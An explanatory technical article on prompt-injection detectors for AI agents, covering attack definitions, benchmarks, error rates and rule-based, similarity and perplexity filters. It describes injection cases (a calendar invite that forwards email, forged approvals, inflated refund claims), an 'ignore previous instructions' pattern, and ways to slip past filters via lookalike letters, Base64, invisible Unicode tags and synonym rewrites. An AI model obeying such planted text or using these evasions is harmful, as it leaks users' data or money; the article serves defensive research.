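# Input classifiers for prompt injection and their isolation from the agent's context window

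## Agents, context windows and where an input classifier sits

A prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. It became a practical security problem once companies connected language models to email, calendars, web browsers and payment systems, because a stranger can write text that ends up in any of these. One defence is an input classifier, or detector, which is a separate program or model that reads incoming text before the agent's language model does and labels it as injected or benign. Some detectors are lists of suspicious phrases, some are small models trained for the job, and some are general-purpose language models prompted to judge the text.

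### The agent loop

An agent is a language model that carries out a user's task by calling tools in a loop and reading what they return. The model only produces text, so an ordinary program runs the tools. The program sends the model a prompt, checks the reply for a request to use a tool (such as searching the mailbox or opening a file), and runs the tool. It then adds the result, called the tool output, to the end of the prompt and sends the extended prompt back to the model. InfoQ (2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where the tool calls and the model's reasoning are both added to the initial prompt, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a closing message for the user.

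A model's context window is all the text it reads when it produces its next output. OpenAI defines the window as the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that one call to the model can use, including output, and warns that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and use the window up. Anthropic lists system instructions, tools, external data and message history among its contents. So the developer's rules, the user's request and the tool results all end up in one sequence of text.

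Suppose a user asks an assistant to look up Thursday's meetings and email a summary to a colleague. The agent calls the calendar tool, which returns a list of events with their descriptions. One event is an invitation from someone outside the company, who wrote its description. After two lines about the agenda, the description asks for a copy of a certain email to be sent to an outside address, in a sentence written as though it came from the user. The program adds the list to the context window, so at the next step the model receives both the user's request and the fake one, and it has a tool that can send email. If it acts on both, the colleague gets the summary and the user may not notice that anything else was sent. If it ignores the fake request at this step, the description remains in the context window and the program sends it to the model again with later calls.

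Calendar invitations are a realistic route for prompt injection. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2025 demonstration in which an emailed invitation let attackers locate a target, extract data and turn on a boiler.

### One stream of text

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a field meant for, say, a username, and a carelessly written program pastes them into its own query, where the database runs them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text can never run as a command. Language models have no equivalent. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model does not distinguish data from instructions and only predicts the next token from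 the text so far. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way programmers mitigated SQL injection.

Role tags look like such a marker. They label each stretch of text a modern model receives as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning, and the model is supposed to treat tool text as information, not as instructions. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how the tags affect the model's internal activations. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each tag in turn and trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell from those activations which tag was present. Because the passages were identical, the probe could only learn the effect of the tag. They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening. It identified the model's reasoning mostly by the wording,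 and the tags made little difference. The average probability it gave that this text was reasoning was 85% with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the entire conversation inside user tags.

Ye and colleagues also applied these probes to 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. Success rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where they measured the most. This is a correlation, but in a separate experiment they reworded their attacks without changing the argument, and success fell from 61% to 10%, which suggests that style is at least part of the cause. In the calendar example, then, the model can give some of the user's authority to a sentence that sounds like the user, whatever tag the program puts around it. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) had earlier proposed a formal definition of the separation between instructions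 and data for models that answer a single prompt, and a way to estimate it without access to a model's internal states.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The term "prompt injection" caught on in September 2022, though a Twitter user had written of a "prompt-injection attack" that May. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was instructed to translate a sentence into French, but the sentence was itself an instruction to ignore the translation request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection and hoped for the same fix, an interface that would take instructions and data as separate inputs. In April 2023 he added a note to the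 post saying that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

Goodside's examples are direct injections, in which the attacker types to the model. The same week, Twitter users also used direct injections to get a recruitment start-up's bot to threaten to overthrow the president.

In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the model will read later instead of prompting the model directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it on real systems, including Bing's GPT-4 chat, which followed instructions hidden from the user on a web page. They listed many ways to deliver the instructions, including pages that a search will return, emails, code repositories, and text that a user copies from a website and pastes into a chat. They also compared processing retrieved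 text to running arbitrary code, which fits the calendar example. The user is usually the victim of an indirect injection, whereas in a direct injection the user attacks somebody's application. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, adds that the attack may not need any input from the user.

Jailbreaking means getting a model to break the safety rules its maker built into it. Willison (2024) complained that people kept calling this prompt injection. *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, on maxime.sh, quotes his definitions, under which prompt injection requires a developer's trusted prompt and someone else's untrusted text to be joined in the same string. However, according to the security vendor Pillar Security, two widely used catalogues of AI threats, OWASP's Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS, both list jailbreaking under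 prompt injection.

The difference matters in practice for detection. A filter that looks for requests for forbidden content would not flag the calendar event, because forwarding an email breaks no safety rule and the agent should do it if the user had asked for it.

### Between the tool and the context window

The input classifier runs after the calendar tool returns its list and before the program adds that list to the context window. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, evaluated fifteen detectors in this position, where the detector screens every tool output and the program responds to a flag by either dropping the output or stopping the task and asking a human. Both responses keep the attacker's sentence out of the context window, but they also keep out the legitimate entries in the same list, so a false alarm leaves the user's task unfinished.

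Liu calls detectors the easiest defence to adopt because developers don't have to change the agent or the model. Model developers can instead train the model to ignore instructions in data, and system designers can keep untrusted text away from the component that plans the agent's actions. David C puts more weight on structural limits of this last kind, which use ordinary non-AI safeguards to restrict what the system can do, than on attempts to stop malicious text from reaching the model.

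An action classifier would sit later in the loop, because it judges the outgoing email instead of the incoming event. A check that runs before the agent's next step is not necessarily separate from the agent. For example, a developer could ask the agent's own model, in the same conversation, whether the event looks safe, and a payload (the attacker's text inside the content) could then influence the answer.

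### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors produce a score between 0 and 1 for each text, and the developer picks a threshold, often 0.5, at or above which the text counts as injected. Two rates describe the result. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign texts that the detector flags, and the true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of injected texts that it flags:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{\text{benign texts flagged}}{\text{all benign texts}}, \qquad \text{TPR} = \frac{\text{injected texts flagged}}{\text{all injected texts}}.$$

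Raising the threshold can lower both rates but never raises them, so a TPR means little without the FPR at the same threshold. Researchers therefore often set the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of benign texts, and report the TPR there. The table gives Liu's figures for three detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks.

| Detector | FPR at threshold 0.5 | Tasks with at least one false alarm | TPR at 1% FPR |
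| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% |

The first two columns come from 339 benign tool outputs across 97 tasks, and the last from a set of 585 benign and 432 injected outputs. PIGuard's 2.1% is therefore about 9 of the 432 injections, compared with about 355 for Horizon-Labs. One of PIGuard's false alarms, scored at 1.00, was a banking tool's message that a password had been updated. The results make all three look slightly better than they should, because Liu chose the 1% threshold on the same benign outputs he used for scoring, whereas a real deployment would have to choose it in advance.

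As the column on tasks shows, flagging 29.5% of outputs stops 59.8% of tasks, because an agent reads several tool outputs per task (about 3.5 on average here) and one false alarm is enough to stop it. Even a 1% false alarm rate may be too high. If false alarms were independent, an agent that read 200 benign tool outputs would have a probability of $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%, of triggering at least one. Real false alarms cluster on particular kinds of output, so the true figure could be well below that, but a long-running agent still needs a much stricter threshold than a short-running one.

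### Injections on the open web

How often a detector's inputs contain a real injection matters as much as its error rates, but until recently there was little data on this. In a post of 23 April, Google (2026) reported searching for well-known injection phrases in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion web pages. Its researchers used the Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, then reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, requests for AI summaries to include some context, attempts to promote a business over its rivals, and pages trying to keep agents away. They also found a small number of attempts at data theft and several sites with commands to delete the reader's files, mostly crude. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

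That 32% is a relative increase, and Google gives no count, so it may describe growth from a very small base. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports absolute numbers. Across 1.2 billion URLs, about half of the October 2025 crawl, it confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly 8 pages in a million. A detector with a 1% false positive rate, run on a random million of those pages, would raise about 10,000 false alarms and catch at most 8 pages with a known injection.

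An agent's real odds of encountering an attack are probably different from what the two studies found. Both searched for known phrases and would miss an attack in unfamiliar wording. Agents don't read random pages, and an attacker will put the text where agents are likely to look. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and all private inboxes and calendars.

Most prompt injections found on web pages don't seem to work very well. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials on 13 models and found that compliance peaked at 8%, for smaller models reading plain text, and dropped to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the page kept its structure. About 70% of the injections they found were in parts of a page that a browser never displays, such as headers, comments and metadata, so they reach an agent only if its browsing tool returns those parts.

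Some attackers want money. *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the security firm Forcepoint found a page with a complete PayPal transaction written out for agents that can make payments. Neither Forcepoint nor Google saw sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint took the reuse of templates across several domains as a sign of organised tooling. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that another firm, Zscaler, had found sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

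Both web studies also had problems with false alarms. Khodayari and colleagues found 27,860 phrase matches in Common Crawl and discarded more than half after review. Google found that most hits from a naive search were harmless research papers, teaching material and security articles that quote injections to explain them.

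## What counts as an injection

Harmless pages can quote injections word for word, so a classifier needs a definition of an injection that doesn't rely on wording alone. Researchers use at least three such definitions, which give different results for emails and files that agents read every day.

### Three definitions

The broadest definition counts any instruction that appears in data as an injection. Under this definition, tool output should only supply information, so instructions don't belong there. A detector can apply it by examining only the text.

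A narrower definition counts an instruction only if it departs from the user's task. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, write this down formally. The user's task has an instruction $s_t$ and some data $x_t$, and the attacker's task has its own instruction $s_e$, data $x_e$ and correct response $r_e$. The attacker turns the user's data into

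$$x_c = x_t \,\|\, z \,\|\, s_e \,\|\, x_e,$$

where $\|$ joins strings and $z$ is a separator, for instance a line claiming that the original task is finished. The attack succeeds if the model, given $s_t$ and $x_c$, produces a response that means the same as $r_e$. *PIPETTE* (2026) applies the idea to agents, where the injected string tells the agent to carry out a task that differs from the user's. *AlignSentinel* (2026) builds a detector on a similar distinction. Such a detector needs the user's request as well as the text, since the same sentence can belong to one user's task and not to another's.

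The third definition counts text that causes an action the user has not authorised. Taken literally, this makes the label depend on the agent, because the same email would be an injection if it tricked a weak model but not if a careful model ignored it. An input classifier also runs before the agent acts, so it cannot observe what the text causes. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by defining an injection as content aimed at influencing a decision that its source has no authority to make. To apply this definition, a detector needs the text, the task and some record of who may decide what.

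### Four hard cases

The table applies the definitions to four texts that an agent might read.

| Text | Any instruction (needs the text) | Off-task instruction (needs text and task) | Unauthorised influence (needs text, task and authorisation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A supplier's honest email asks for a reply confirming receipt | False alarm | False alarm if the user only wanted a summary | Correct |
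| A project's own file tells coding agents how to build it | False alarm | Correct if the task involves building | Correct |
| A buyer makes a false claim about refund policy, with no command | Miss | Miss | Correct, if the detector knows which record decides refunds |
| A web page makes an unrelated but harmless request | Correct | Correct | Miss, if only tool calls count as actions |

Business email is full of requests, so a detector that flags every instruction would drop much of an ordinary inbox. A detector that is given the user's task does better if the user told the agent to answer routine messages. But if the user asked for a summary of unread mail, replying to a supplier who wants confirmation is not part of that task, so the detector drops an email that the summary should mention. Under the authorisation definition, the supplier may ask for a reply and the user decides whether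 the agent may send one, so the email passes. An action classifier should then check whether the agent sends something it shouldn't.

Build files exist to give instructions, and so do agent skills, which are files that an agent loads to learn a procedure. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) points out that skills have no defined separation between instructions and data. It also cites a survey in which 17,822 of 142,836 published skills referred to untrusted external sources of instructions. Knowing the agent's task only partly helps a detector tell injections from legitimate instructions. An agent that has to fix a bug usually needs to build the project, so legitimate build instructions and a build step added by an attacker are both relevant to the task, and the difference is who wrote them. In the simulated repository that Zhang and colleagues built, a maintainer's project decisions outrank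 anything an outside contributor writes, but a detector that receives only the text may be unable to tell which of them wrote it.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the false claim with a dispute over a damaged item. The user tells the agent to settle the dispute and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record, where the authorised amount is 899.99 dollars. The buyer's evidence gives the amount as 1,074.99 dollars. The buyer can justify the higher figure by, for example, inventing a policy that adds repair costs, warning that a smaller refund will trigger a chargeback, or saying that the displayed amount leaves out an allowance. None of these requires a command, and the user did ask the agent to decide the refund, so neither instruction-based definition covers the attack. *SPA* (2026) describes a similar case in which the agent follows the steps the user intended but sends the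 money to a bank account that the attacker supplied.

A lie in a tool output is not always an injection. If the user only wants to know what reason the buyer gave, the buyer is the proper source, and Zhang and colleagues would classify a false reason as misinformation.

They tested 1,343 attacks of this sort, each relying on a single justification, on five models. Without a defence, the overall success rate was 17.0%. With a defence that detects and removes injected text, the rate was 2.4% for attacks that stated the attacker's goal outright, 9.5% for attacks that reinterpreted a displayed value, and 12.1% for attacks that misstated the current facts. Attacks that misstated facts also succeeded more often than plain statements of the goal when there was no defence, which may explain some of the difference. Attacks that reinterpreted displayed values did not, so the detector does seem to have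 more trouble with those.

The authorisation definition works in the refund case because the user named the record that decides the amount. People usually give less careful instructions. The rule can also be hard to apply even when it is spelled out. Two annotators independently checked 111 draft cases against the benchmark's three conditions. They agreed 84.7% of the time on whether the user's request settled the decision against the attacker, compared with 92.8% and 98.2% on the other two conditions.

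The harmless request could be text on a product page that tells any AI reading it to end its answer with a limerick. This is an instruction unrelated to the user's question, so it counts as an injection under the first two definitions. Under the authorisation definition, it counts only if the agent's written answer is an action. Some developers might let the limerick through, but others will want to know about it because someone could later put a worse instruction on the same page.

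### Attack goals in BIPIA

Benchmarks build in their own answers to these questions. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, introduced BIPIA, which they describe as the first benchmark for indirect injection. They wrote 250 malicious instructions and inserted them at the beginning, middle or end of emails, news articles, tables and answers to programming questions. They sorted the instructions into three groups of text attacks and two of code attacks, which Liu condenses into three goals:

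- An action goal makes the agent do something consequential, such as sending money, forwarding a file or running code.
- A task-relevant goal changes how the model answers the user's own question, for example by having it reverse the text or encode it in Base64.
- A task-irrelevant goal gives the model an unrelated job, such as analysing the sentiment of some other passage.

The shorter list is easier to work with, but it doesn't cover everything. One of the original groups, targeted attacks, includes advertising and propaganda, where the harm is in the content of the answer the user receives and no tool call is needed.

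Task-relevant goals fit the off-task definition poorly, because an answer in Base64 still answers the user's question. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) uses attack instructions that keep as much of the user's task as possible and change one thing that matters, such as a claim in the answer. It excludes changes that affect only wording or formatting, so some of BIPIA's task-relevant attacks would not qualify.

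In the BIPIA experiments, task-relevant and targeted attacks succeeded more often than task-irrelevant ones, especially against GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Yi and colleagues suggest that models accept the goals of these more successful attacks more easily because the goals need not conflict with the original task. Those models are now old, but if the explanation still holds, a detector that looks for departures from the task will be weakest against some of the more effective attacks. It would be stronger against unrelated harmless requests, although Liu found that these were the hardest for most existing detectors to catch.

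*SoK* (2026), a survey of the attack space, notes that BIPIA's injected sentences are plain commands, so the benchmark is of little use for testing false claims. Liu points out that AgentDojo's goals are all actions and that its attack templates are explicit instructions to the model. A detector could therefore do well on both benchmarks without ever being given anything like the buyer's invented refund policy.

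### False authority in 8,400 emails

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (May 2026) tested two detectors on emails that give an AI assistant no commands. They had a language model write 4,200 pairs of professional emails, with the two versions in each pair identical except for one clause. In one pair, a contracts department sends a revised supplier agreement. The attack version asserts authority by adding that company rules have already cleared the recipient's assistant to send acknowledgements, while the neutral version adds that an automated reply would be fine. Both versions mention the assistant, so a detector can't identify the attack from that word. They also barred the attack versions from telling the assistant to do anything or using stock phrases about ignoring instructions.

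Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian ran Meta's Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2 on all 8,400 emails, counting the authority-asserting ones as injected, and reported the AUROC. This is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It equals the probability that a random injected text gets a higher score $S$ than a random benign one, with ties counting half:

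$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{injected}} > S_{\text{benign}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(S_{\text{injected}} = S_{\text{benign}}).$$

A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59. The older Prompt Guard scored 0.43, so it had a slight tendency to give the neutral emails higher scores.

AUROC can overstate how useful a detector is. As Jia and colleagues explain, it measures how well the scores rank texts, and a good ranking doesn't guarantee a threshold that works in practice. In one of Liu's tests, giving a detector the user's request raised its AUROC from 0.86 to 0.91 but lowered its TPR at 1% FPR from 20.1% to 9.0%. Values near 0.5 are easier to interpret, because they mean that the scores barely indicate which version of the email the detector received.

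Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian take this as evidence that attacks can work through context instead of syntax. They draw on contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, which judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what conditions it may be shared. They apply the same test to an agent's actions. An attacker misrepresents one of these details so that the action would be appropriate if the false detail were true. A fake system label, for example, misrepresents the sender. They count even the familiar demand to ignore earlier instructions as a crude claim to have authorisation. As models learn to resist crude claims, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect attackers to switch to plausible ones.

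The trouble for a defender is that plausible claims are often true. If an email requests a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it, a defence that ignores every such statement will ignore real approvals too. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian turn this into a short theorem. Suppose the agent observes exactly the same thing in two situations, one in which the approval is real and one in which an attacker made it up. It has to act with the same probability $p$ in both, so

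$$P(\text{acts} \mid \text{made up}) + P(\text{refuses} \mid \text{real}) = p + (1 - p) = 1,$$

and at least one of the two errors has a probability of one half or more. The same reasoning covers a classifier if "acts" becomes "lets the email through". Pairs like this are everywhere for a classifier that reads only the email, since any true statement of approval could appear word for word in a fraudulent message. Knowing the user's task would separate some of the pairs, and looking up the approval would separate more.

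The AUROC figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. The classifiers received only the email, but the label depends on what the user had authorised, which the email doesn't establish. The neutral emails invite a reply and the attack emails give no command, so a detector of instructions might reasonably score the neutral ones as more suspicious. That could be why Prompt Guard scored below 0.5. A classifier trained on these pairs could probably separate them by recognising claims of prior approval, but it would then flag honest claims too. The scores therefore mainly show what Meta's models had learned to detect, and the argument for a more general limit has to come from the theorem.

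Most of the emails were also poor attacks. When the user had authorised only reading tasks, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, replied to 54.0% of the authority-asserting emails and 49.8% of the neutral ones, so the false authority added about four percentage points to a mistake the model was already making. Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the original emails succeeded in one of 150 scenarios (0.67%). The success rate reached 96.7% only after a second instance of Claude Sonnet 4.6, set up as the attacker, rewrote the emails in up to three separate attempts of up to 15 rounds each. It usually forged an earlier message from the user and quoted it in the thread. The AUROC figures cover only the original emails.

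Software could check whether a message from the user is forged, for example against the user's sent mail. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that verification can separate the two situations, and that their theorem doesn't prove such pairs exist in every deployment. But they argue that each check covers only some claims and an attacker can move on to others. That seems right for an agent with broad access and little supervision, and less so for one with a narrow job, where the few important claims can all be checked against records. In either case, verification doesn't help a classifier that sees only the email. If the reply is right, it excuses Prompt Guard's scores, but it also implies that the text alone isn't enough.

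### Over-defence and NotInject

Prompt Guard has the opposite problem of flagging harmless text because it contains words common in injections. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) calls this over-defence. (This is Xiaogeng Liu, not the Liu who compared fifteen detectors.) In one example, a programmer asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code. A detector from the company Protect AI put nearly all its attention on "ignore" and labelled the question an injection.

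To measure the problem, Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject. They ranked words by frequency in a collection of injections and in a collection of ordinary prompts, and kept the words that ranked much higher among the injections. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers then removed words with no real connection to attacks. GPT-4o-mini used the remaining trigger words to write 339 harmless sentences, 113 with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three, and the researchers checked them by hand. The table compares each detector's accuracy on these sentences with the share of real attacks it caught in two other datasets, one of them BIPIA.

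| Detector | NotInject sentences correctly passed | Attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt Guard | 0.88% | 97.10% |
| Protect AI v2 | 56.64% | 48.60% |
| Lakera Guard | 87.61% | 53.19% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 99.71% | 28.28% |
| GPT-4o, prompted as a detector | 86.73% | 79.10% |
| InjecGuard | 87.32% | 77.39% |

Prompt Guard passed only 3 of the 339 NotInject sentences. Its 97.10% detection rate is therefore weak evidence that it can recognise an attack, since it also flagged almost everything that merely sounded like one. A good NotInject score is also weak evidence on its own, because a program that approved every text would get 100%. Llama Guard 3, a general safety filter, scores close to that but misses most attacks. The same caution applies to the results in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which tested general safety filters on NotInject. Several raised few or no false alarms. The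 worst, Granite, had a false alarm rate of 1.77% with one trigger word and 10.62% with three.

Li and Liu designed the training of their own detector, InjecGuard, to reduce over-defence. After a first round of training, they fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and noted which ones it labelled as attacks. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences around those tokens, added the sentences to the training data and retrained the model from scratch. Accuracy on NotInject rose from 64.31% to 87.32%, and detection did not get worse. They say this improvement uses no over-defence dataset. However, the same language model wrote the new training sentences and the test sentences, in much the same way, so part of the gain may come from training on that style.

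Results on other kinds of text support that suspicion. In Liu's comparison, InjecGuard gave every input the same score as PIGuard did, the detector that raised so many false alarms on AgentDojo's tool outputs. InjecGuard flagged 24.6% of passages from GitHub README files. The flagged passages were full of HTML tables, badges and links but didn't contain unusually many instructions. When Liu removed the markup, the rate fell to 5.6%.

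## Rule-based filters

A developer writes the criteria for a rule-based filter. InjecGuard, by contrast, learned its criteria from examples, so nobody could predict that it would flag README files full of HTML. Some rule-based filters run a language model, but only to produce a number that a fixed rule compares with a threshold.

### Matching known phrases

A pattern rule flags text that contains a particular sequence of words. Developers usually write these rules as regular expressions, a notation for strings with optional and alternative parts. One regular expression can cover nine phrases by matching "ignore", then optionally "all" or "my", then "previous", "prior" or "earlier", then "instructions". It also matches a colleague's harmless email that says "ignore my earlier instructions, the car park is open again".

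Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited a larger rule engine that they had built themselves. It runs 93 regular expressions in seven categories, including prompt leakage and data exfiltration. It also checks for words that suggest an attempt at control ("override"), a sensitive item ("password") or a reference to the rules ("policy"), and it discounts weak signals if the text contains ordinary work words such as "debug" or "explain". From all this it assigns the text $x$ an injection mode $m(x)$, which can be "none", and a risk score $r(x)$ between 0 and 100. It flags the text if

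$$m(x) \neq \text{none} \quad \text{or} \quad r(x) > 50.$$

An attacker who has read the code can of course put "explain" in the payload.

The engine flagged 6.05% of the benign texts in a 5,000-sample test. The rate on ordinary text could well be higher, because 65.6% of the samples were inside one of five fixed wrappers. In paired comparisons from the same audit, adding a wrapper cut the false-positive rate from 21.2% to 3.2%.

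A filter does not have to block the whole text when a rule matches. The filter in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) can also attach a warning or replace the matching segment with a placeholder, depending on its confidence. In the calendar example, replacing only the matching segment would keep the legitimate entries.

### Normalising text and removing invisible characters

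A pattern for "ignore" doesn't match if the word is written with a Cyrillic "о", although it looks the same to a person. Filters therefore normalise text before matching. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's engine first applies NFKD, a standard Unicode conversion that turns characters such as full-width letters into ordinary ones. NFKD leaves Cyrillic letters alone, so the engine also replaces lookalike characters with Latin letters. It replaces digits with the letters they stand for ("n00n" becomes "noon") and decodes Base64 ("bHVuY2g=" becomes "lunch") and six other encodings. Finally, it runs every pattern on four versions of the text, including the original.

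A rule-based filter needs a separate step for each way an attacker can disguise text. The scanner in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a paper on payments by agents, catches lookalike letters and zero-width characters but misses instructions in Base64 or URL encoding. Attackers can also nest one encoding inside another, so a thorough filter has to keep decoding until the text stops changing and scan the result each time.

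Some characters have no visible form. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) describes hiding a message in Unicode tags, an old set of characters with a counterpart for every ASCII character. A reader can't see them, but the model receives them as distinct tokens. *enclawed* (2026), a security framework for AI assistants, removes zero-width and text-direction characters and replaces control characters with a visible symbol. Its list omits the tag characters, so a message hidden in them would get through.

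Removing characters can also damage legitimate text, such as Persian, whose spelling uses a zero-width character. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark of injections in social web content, found that cleaning up HTML and Unicode made models follow fewer injected instructions, but warns that this may also remove useful content. Silently deleting hidden characters also discards good evidence of an attack. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the normalised version and raising an alert if control or formatting characters have disappeared.

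### Similarity to stored attacks

Similarity search replaces the list of phrases with a collection of known attacks. As *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) explains, a model converts each stored attack into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and does the same for each incoming text. With $e(x)$ as the embedding of the text and $A$ as the collection, one simple score is the highest cosine similarity to any stored attack:

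$$s(x) = \max_{a \in A} \frac{e(x) \cdot e(a)}{\|e(x)\|\,\|e(a)\|}.$$

The filter flags the text if $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold. "The meeting is at noon" and "we're getting together at twelve" share few words but should have similar embeddings, so storing one would help the filter find the other. The collection can also include benign texts. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's system compares each input with 565 stored texts, at least 176 of them benign, and caps the risk score of inputs that resemble the benign ones.

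A simpler method compares words directly. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) adapts an algorithm that biologists use to align DNA sequences. The method lines up the incoming text with about 80 stored attack templates, adding 3 points for a matching word and 2 for a listed synonym, and subtracting 1 for a mismatch or gap. If a template were "cancel the earlier booking", the text "cancel that previous booking" would score $3 - 1 + 2 + 3 = 7$, compared with 12 for an exact copy.

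Munirathinam's regular expressions caught 1 of 60 attacks in deepset, a public collection with many paraphrased attacks, and adding the alignment detector raised that to 14. False alarms on the NotInject sentences rose from 3 to 13 out of 339, partly because, under the synonym list, requests such as "show me the instructions for a chemistry demonstration" resemble attempts to extract a system prompt. Munirathinam then rewrote 20 attacks with synonyms that were not on the list. The alignment detector had caught 19 of the originals but caught none of the rewritten versions. The sample is small, but the list is public, so a real attacker could do the same.

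### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter doesn't need examples of attacks. It targets payloads built by an optimisation program, which tries out tokens until the model complies and often ends up with gibberish. A language model gives each token $x_i$ a probability based on the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a text of $n$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right).$$

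If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The filter flags text whose perplexity is above a threshold $T$.

Averaging can hide a short payload. Suppose an email has 190 ordinary tokens with a probability of 1/20 each and 10 gibberish tokens with a probability of 1/50,000 each. Its overall perplexity is only about 30. The windowed version, which *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) sets out, calculates perplexity separately for every run of $L$ tokens:

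$$\text{PPL}_j = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=j}^{j+L-1} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right),$$

and flags the text if the largest $\text{PPL}_j$ is above the threshold. With $L = 10$, the gibberish in the email has a perplexity of 50,000.

In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested whole-text and windowed perplexity filters on jailbreaks that ended in a string of optimised tokens. The filters caught at least 99% of the jailbreaks on each of five models, but the whole-text filter also flagged an average of 6.3% of ordinary requests, and the windowed filter 8.9%. When the researchers made the optimiser keep perplexity low as well, almost all of its attacks passed the whole-text filter and about 20% passed the windowed one, but the attacks worked no better than the harmful request on its own. Shorter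 strings of 10 tokens did better, succeeding 52% of the time and passing the windowed filter 32% of the time.

But attackers can also write fluent sentences. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, tested a perplexity filter on emails that an agent read, with the threshold set to flag 1% of benign emails. On two versions of Gemini 1.5, the filter caught 75% and 69% of the gibberish attacks. It caught none of the attacks from two other methods, which produce ordinary language, though nobody had adapted those attacks to evade it.

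*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures, but for attacks on a language model that grades translations. The attacker submits a deliberately bad translation containing text meant to raise its grade. Without a filter, about 59.7% of attacks succeeded. A perplexity filter reduced this to 27.7%, and a windowed perplexity filter to 21.7%, but they accepted only 43.3% and 40.0% of benign submissions, respectively. These are averages over six translation directions, with standard deviations of 23 and 25 percentage points. One of the languages was Yoruba, and a model's perplexity depends on how well it has learned a language, which may explain some of the spread.

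The rates for agents could be quite different, but choosing a threshold would still be hard because tool outputs are full of code and URLs, which tend to have high perplexity. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that perplexity varied so much between ordinary examples that any threshold would produce many errors. One of the attacks it tested raised the maximum perplexity of only 2 of 21 texts.

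### Speed and repeatability

Pattern rules need very little computation. In *The Mirror Design Pattern*, Corll (2026) ran 75 regular expressions in under a millisecond per text, compared with a median of 49 milliseconds for the smallest Prompt Guard 2 model. Khodayari and colleagues chose phrase matching for their web study because machine-learning detectors required too much computation for more than a billion pages. They searched for 3,963 phrases at once, using an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the length of the text.

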